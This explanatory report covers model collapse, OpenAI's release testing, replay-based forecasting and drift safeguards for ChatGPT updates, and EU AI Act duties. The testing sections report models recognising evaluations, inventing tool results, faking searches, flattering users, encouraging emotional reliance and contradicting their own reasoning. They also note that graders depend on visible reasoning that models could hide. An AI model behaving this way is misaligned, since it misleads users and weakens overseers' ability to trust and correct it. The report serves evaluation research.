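Repeated training can degrade a model even if users don't influence it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the loss of performance when developers train successive generations of models on more and more AI-generated data. The definition includes repeated fine-tuning, so it could apply to an assistant that learns from its own answers.

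Rare knowledge is especially easy to lose. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers about medicines mentions an unusual but dangerous interaction, and the developers train the next model on 1,000 of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, because $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. In that case, a model trained only on this sample would never mention the interaction, and neither would any later model trained only on its answers.

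Errors in common knowledge can build up as well. Suppose a model estimates a single number, such as the average length of a good answer, from $n$ examples written by people. If the lengths have a variance of $\sigma^2$, the estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the developers then discard those examples and train the next model on $n$ examples generated by the first, they add another $\sigma^2/n$ to the error variance. If they repeat this for each new model, the 20th has 20 times the error variance of the first, and the error variance keeps growing with each model after that.

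The main reply to this worry is that nobody has to throw the original data away. If the developers keep every batch, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the total, so its random error adds only $1/k^2$ as much variance. However many generations follow, the total stays below

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\approx1.64\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

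*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit and studies training that reuses the original data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise finds that error levels off when real and generated data accumulate. It argues that accumulation prevents collapse, whereas some earlier researchers had concluded that accumulation only delays collapse.

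*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a less optimistic conclusion, that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. That paper compares a mixture with the same total amount of purely real data, and a mixture can be worse than real data without getting worse with each generation. The results on accumulation concern whether the error keeps growing. *Position* (2025), which defends accumulation, accepts that the proportion of real data is a fair question but argues that models can avoid collapse without keeping that proportion above a fixed level.

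Keeping all the old data slows the correction of old errors, a drawback this debate tends to overlook. Hardt calculates how quickly a model loses its original errors when each round adds some reliable new data alongside the model's own output. Suppose 10% of each round's data is reliable. If the company trains only on the latest round, 12% of the original error is left after 20 rounds. If it keeps all the old data, and the starting dataset was the same size as each round's addition, about 77% is left because the old mistakes are still in the training data. His calculation assumes unlimited data in every round, so it leaves out the random sampling errors that make throwing data away dangerous.

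The sensible compromise for an assistant is to keep examples that people wrote or experts verified and to discard old model answers, particularly those with known faults. This is also consistent with the argument for on-policy data. Kongsilp's models replayed only recent lessons, so a bad week could displace all the good ones. That was only part of the problem, because models in the shop that learned from true outcomes stayed good under the same rule.

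The mixture also has to include whatever the company wants to preserve. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture to make up at least 8% of the model's output. When half of the training data consisted of original photographs, with equal numbers of every kind, all four were below the target after 20 rounds. When the researchers chose photographs to favour those four kinds, all of them stayed above it, although original photographs made up only a third of the data. Likewise, developers who want an assistant to keep mentioning a rare drug interaction should include examples of it in every round of training, because an ordinary sample of conversations may not contain any.

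## Testing updates before release and watching them afterwards

Well-chosen training data makes a bad update less likely, but a company still has to check each new version before people rely on it. In its account of the April 2025 failure, OpenAI also described how it reviews ChatGPT updates.

### The checks in order

OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Every version gets the same prompts, so a lower score usually reflects a change in the model rather than in what people ask. But these tests measure only what somebody thought to include, and models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own responses into tests and real use. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Exam-style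 questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often gave the tests away. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but its score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Safety tests can block a release. OpenAI tests how its models handle requests from malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, it also checks whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it has people inside and outside the company try to provoke failures. These tests can expose severe failures that ordinary use would rarely reveal, but they don't measure how often such failures will happen. OpenAI introduced a harder set of prompts after its models came close to the maximum score on the earlier ones, but even the harder set misses some failures. On its extremism prompts, four successive versions, from GPT-5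 to GPT-5.4, had a failure rate of 0.0%, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses.

Next, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They can notice an odd tone that nobody has written a test for, but they are unlikely to find rare faults. A tester who has 500 conversations has only a 5% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000 conversations. It is also easy for a company to overrule testers' impressions, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

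The A/B test comes after the safety checks and is the first test of how ordinary users react. Both groups use the assistant at the same time, so a holiday or a big news story affects them equally. But the ratings and usage figures that OpenAI compares won't reveal a fault that users enjoy, or one whose effects appear after the test ends.

In a gradual release, the company gives the new version to more users in steps, so that it can stop before a fault reaches everyone. Each step has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to everyone over two days, which is enough time to notice a crash but not to learn whether people regret taking the advice they got.

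After release, the company monitors complaints, ratings and automated counts of bad responses. It has much more data than it had during testing, but it can't easily tell which changes the update caused. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one version was in use than it changed between that version and the next. Comparing the week before a release with the week after can therefore produce a false alarm or hide a real problem. A company can reduce this risk by leaving a small random group of users on the old version for a while.

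A rollback restores the earlier checkpoint and stops the fault from affecting new conversations, but it can't recall a message that someone has already sent to their partner. The faulty version's conversations also stay in the logs, and its effects may remain in users' saved memories. Unless the company removes or marks those conversations, it may train the next version on them.

### Why an A/B test misses rare harm

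Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a person in a particular kind of crisis, and an update raises the share of bad responses to such messages from 10% to 20%. In an A/B test with 100,000 messages in each group, each group will contain about ten of these messages. On average, the old version will give one bad response to them and the new version will give two.

Nobody could draw a conclusion from one extra case. If each group had exactly ten relevant messages, the worse version would have a 38% chance of giving no more bad responses than the better one. Average ratings wouldn't help either, because even if all ten people in the new group clicked thumbs-down, that would be only ten clicks in 100,000 messages.

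An 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level requires about 200 relevant messages in each group, which means about two million messages of all kinds per group. ChatGPT has enough traffic for this, but the new version would give about 40 bad responses to people in crisis, instead of the 20 the old version would have given. The company would also have to find the relevant messages, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would add about 2,000 false alarms in each group.

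It is safer and cheaper to collect 200 relevant conversations first and have both versions answer them. Reviewers can then compare the two responses to each message without users receiving either one.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers described tests of this kind, which they called production evaluations, in a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll. The later study by Williams and colleagues uses a broader sample, because it aims to forecast how often a model will misbehave across ordinary use. It has five steps:

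1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions of an automated grader for each kind, and use its count as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

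The new model seems to have trouble telling these replays from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

#### How good were the forecasts?

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

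| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning calls untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
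| Using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts for tool results and needless questions were impressive. The forecast for emotional reliance showed little change, but the real rate rose to about two and a half times the old one. The forecast in the last row was off by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the test software and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause.

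Replays were better than OpenAI's set of difficult prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A much simpler alternative to the replays is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays beat this assumption on 11 of 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better. They did better than the assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI's summary stresses the large changes, which matter most to a launch decision. But a team doesn't know before a release which behaviours will change substantially, so it can't rely on the replays only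 where they work well.

The forecasts were also less of a prediction than OpenAI's summary implies by calling them pre-registered. The team registered its first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the test software and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts were not clearly better than either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The paper discloses all this and says that the final comparison with the difficult prompts, which favours the replays, isn't confirmatory because the team corrected an error after seeing the results.

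A test on old data showed that the search for new misbehaviour would have found the calculator trick before it reached users in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is the only success so far, and the trick was fairly common.

#### What replays leave out

A behaviour that occurs in a share $\theta$ of responses has a probability of

$$1-(1-\theta)^N$$

of appearing at least once in $N$ replays. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations therefore has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for this, but they haven't yet tested it.

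Each replay also stops after one response, and the earlier answers in the conversation came from the old model, so a replay can't show a new model gradually leading someone into a false belief. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, though an average over 20 behaviours might not reveal this weakness.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because agents act on things outside the conversation, and an unreleased model editing live files could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulations became convincing when this model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool responses. A second model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of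 the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In these simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite this forecast.

#### Privacy and outside checks

Privacy rules and technical limits restrict which conversations OpenAI can replay. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, chats from people who had opted out of training, and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. Their software also couldn't handle attachments, so the test would have missed the request for an audit summary if the user had uploaded the two reports. The forecasts are therefore least informative about office work and about people careful enough to change their settings.

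Outside researchers can't see these conversations, so they can't repeat the test. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. In the version of this experiment that Williams and colleagues report, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's useful for a public dataset of that age, but the predictions were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

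Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. It is more reassuring that the ranking closely matches an earlier one made with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic.

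### Safeguards against drift

Every check described so far can pass an update that is slightly worse than the last one. If a company accepts any fall of less than one point on a 100-point test, ten updates that each lose half a point will all pass, and the assistant will end up five points worse. Several safeguards address this problem, though there is little evidence from live assistants for most of them.

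#### A fixed reference and older versions

The simplest safeguard is to compare each update with a version from several updates ago, as well as with its predecessor. In the ChatGPT data, for example, GPT-5.4 produced abusive or threatening content at a rate of 63.4 per 100,000 responses, which was only 13% above GPT-5.2's rate of 56.0 but about twice GPT-5's rate of 32.0.

Some of that rise may reflect what people asked for. To separate this from the effect of the model, a company can have both models answer the same past conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5's conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 38.6 and GPT-5's was 27.5, so the model was probably responsible for at least part of the first increase.

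The reference used for comparison has to stay the same, which is difficult. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI compares the model with the latest versions of earlier models, which may differ from the versions OpenAI launched. OpenAI also had to recalculate GPT-5's results after the graders changed. To have a reliable reference, a company needs to keep the original weights, system prompt, test prompts and grader together. The test prompts will gradually stop resembling what people ask, so the company also needs a second set that it refreshes regularly.

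#### Limiting how far an update moves the model

Developers can also penalise a model during training for moving too far from a reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, it compares the probability that the new model $\pi$ gives to each possible response $y$ with the probability under the reference $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

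The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, if one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta r$, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

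In a simple example, the assistant starts out equally likely to give the café owner a candid or a flattering answer, the flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e\approx2.7$, which raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If the company keeps the same reference for later updates, the probability stays at 73%. If it uses the latest version as the reference each time, every update multiplies the odds by 2.7. The probability of flattery then reaches 88% after two updates and over 99% after five, even though no single update moves the assistant far from its previous version.

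A permanent reference also holds back improvements, because the penalty applies to every change, good or bad. A reasonable compromise is to move the reference only after a thorough review. Even a fixed reference doesn't correct a bad reward, as the 73% result shows. Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions had a penalty for moving away from the original model and still learned to say goodbye too often. Han and colleagues didn't report a version without the penalty, so it may have prevented a worse result. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a live assistant trained over many updates with and without the penalty.

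#### An independent judge and fresh human labels

If the judge changes along with the model, their mistakes can grow together. Freezing the judge prevents this, but a frozen judge can still be wrong. Some of Kongsilp's simulated assistants collapsed even with a frozen judge, because polite users misled it. A model can also learn to exploit a frozen judge, as it can any fixed reward, so the final tests should use a different judge from the one used in training.

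OpenAI's graders also depend on the tested model's written reasoning, which they check alongside its answer for many kinds of misbehaviour. Future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the judge, the average error in their forecasts rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An assistant that hides its doubts is therefore especially hard to detect from its answers alone.

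Fresh human labels can show whether a judge still works. For each release, people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts should label a random sample of responses, plus extra ones from rare, high-risk subjects. The labellers' standards may also drift as they get used to the assistant's style. Including some responses that reviewers labelled a year ago would reveal this. There is little direct evidence that fresh labels prevent drift in a live assistant. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated and don't report how well those graders matched new human labels for each version.

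#### Records that lead back to the data

When somebody notices a change in behaviour, the company can trace the cause only if it has recorded which data, reward weights and system prompt went into each version. If the behaviour appeared somewhere in 16 successive updates and has remained since, engineers can find the responsible update in four tests by checking the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the cause, and repeating.

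The best evidence for keeping such records is the goblin investigation, which traced a habit to one reward. But it came too late to keep the habit out of GPT-5.5, so records can speed up a diagnosis without stopping the problem from spreading. They also conflict with privacy, because tracing a behaviour to a particular conversation requires the company to keep that conversation, or at least a link to it, for as long as the model is in use.

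### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must remove the risk that biased output shapes what the system later takes in, or reduce it as far as they can, and must take measures against any such loops that remain. Article 15(5) also requires measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data, which could include planted ratings (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*).

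Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to follow a written plan for monitoring it throughout its lifetime. The provider must collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

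#### Is a general assistant covered?

These two articles usually don't cover ordinary chatbots, because such chatbots usually aren't classed as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk explains that a system counts as high-risk if it falls under the product safety laws in the Act's Annex I or the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. For an ordinary chatbot, the Act mainly requires transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system. If a company builds the same model into a tool for screening job applicants, that tool may well be high-risk.

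Other parts of the Act do apply to general assistants. The ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers every AI system, so an assistant that learned to target vulnerable users might violate it. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose systemic risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

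It's also unclear how Article 15(4) applies to updates to assistants. The model's weights are fixed while people use it, and the company trains a new version separately. A narrow reading of "continue to learn" would cover only systems that change themselves while in use, but a broader one would include regular retraining on users' conversations, which creates the same kind of feedback loop. If retraining substantially modifies a high-risk system, it may also require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system complies with the Act. Repeating that assessment would be hard with a release every five hours.

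#### When the duties apply

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties for the products in Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

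These dates apply to Article 15. Article 72 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't list that chapter among those postponed. Article 72's monitoring duty has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers would check compliance with are both postponed.

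Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Act's transitional rules don't specify whether retraining on user feedback counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a hiring tool released in November 2027 could keep learning from its users for years without having to comply with Article 15(4).
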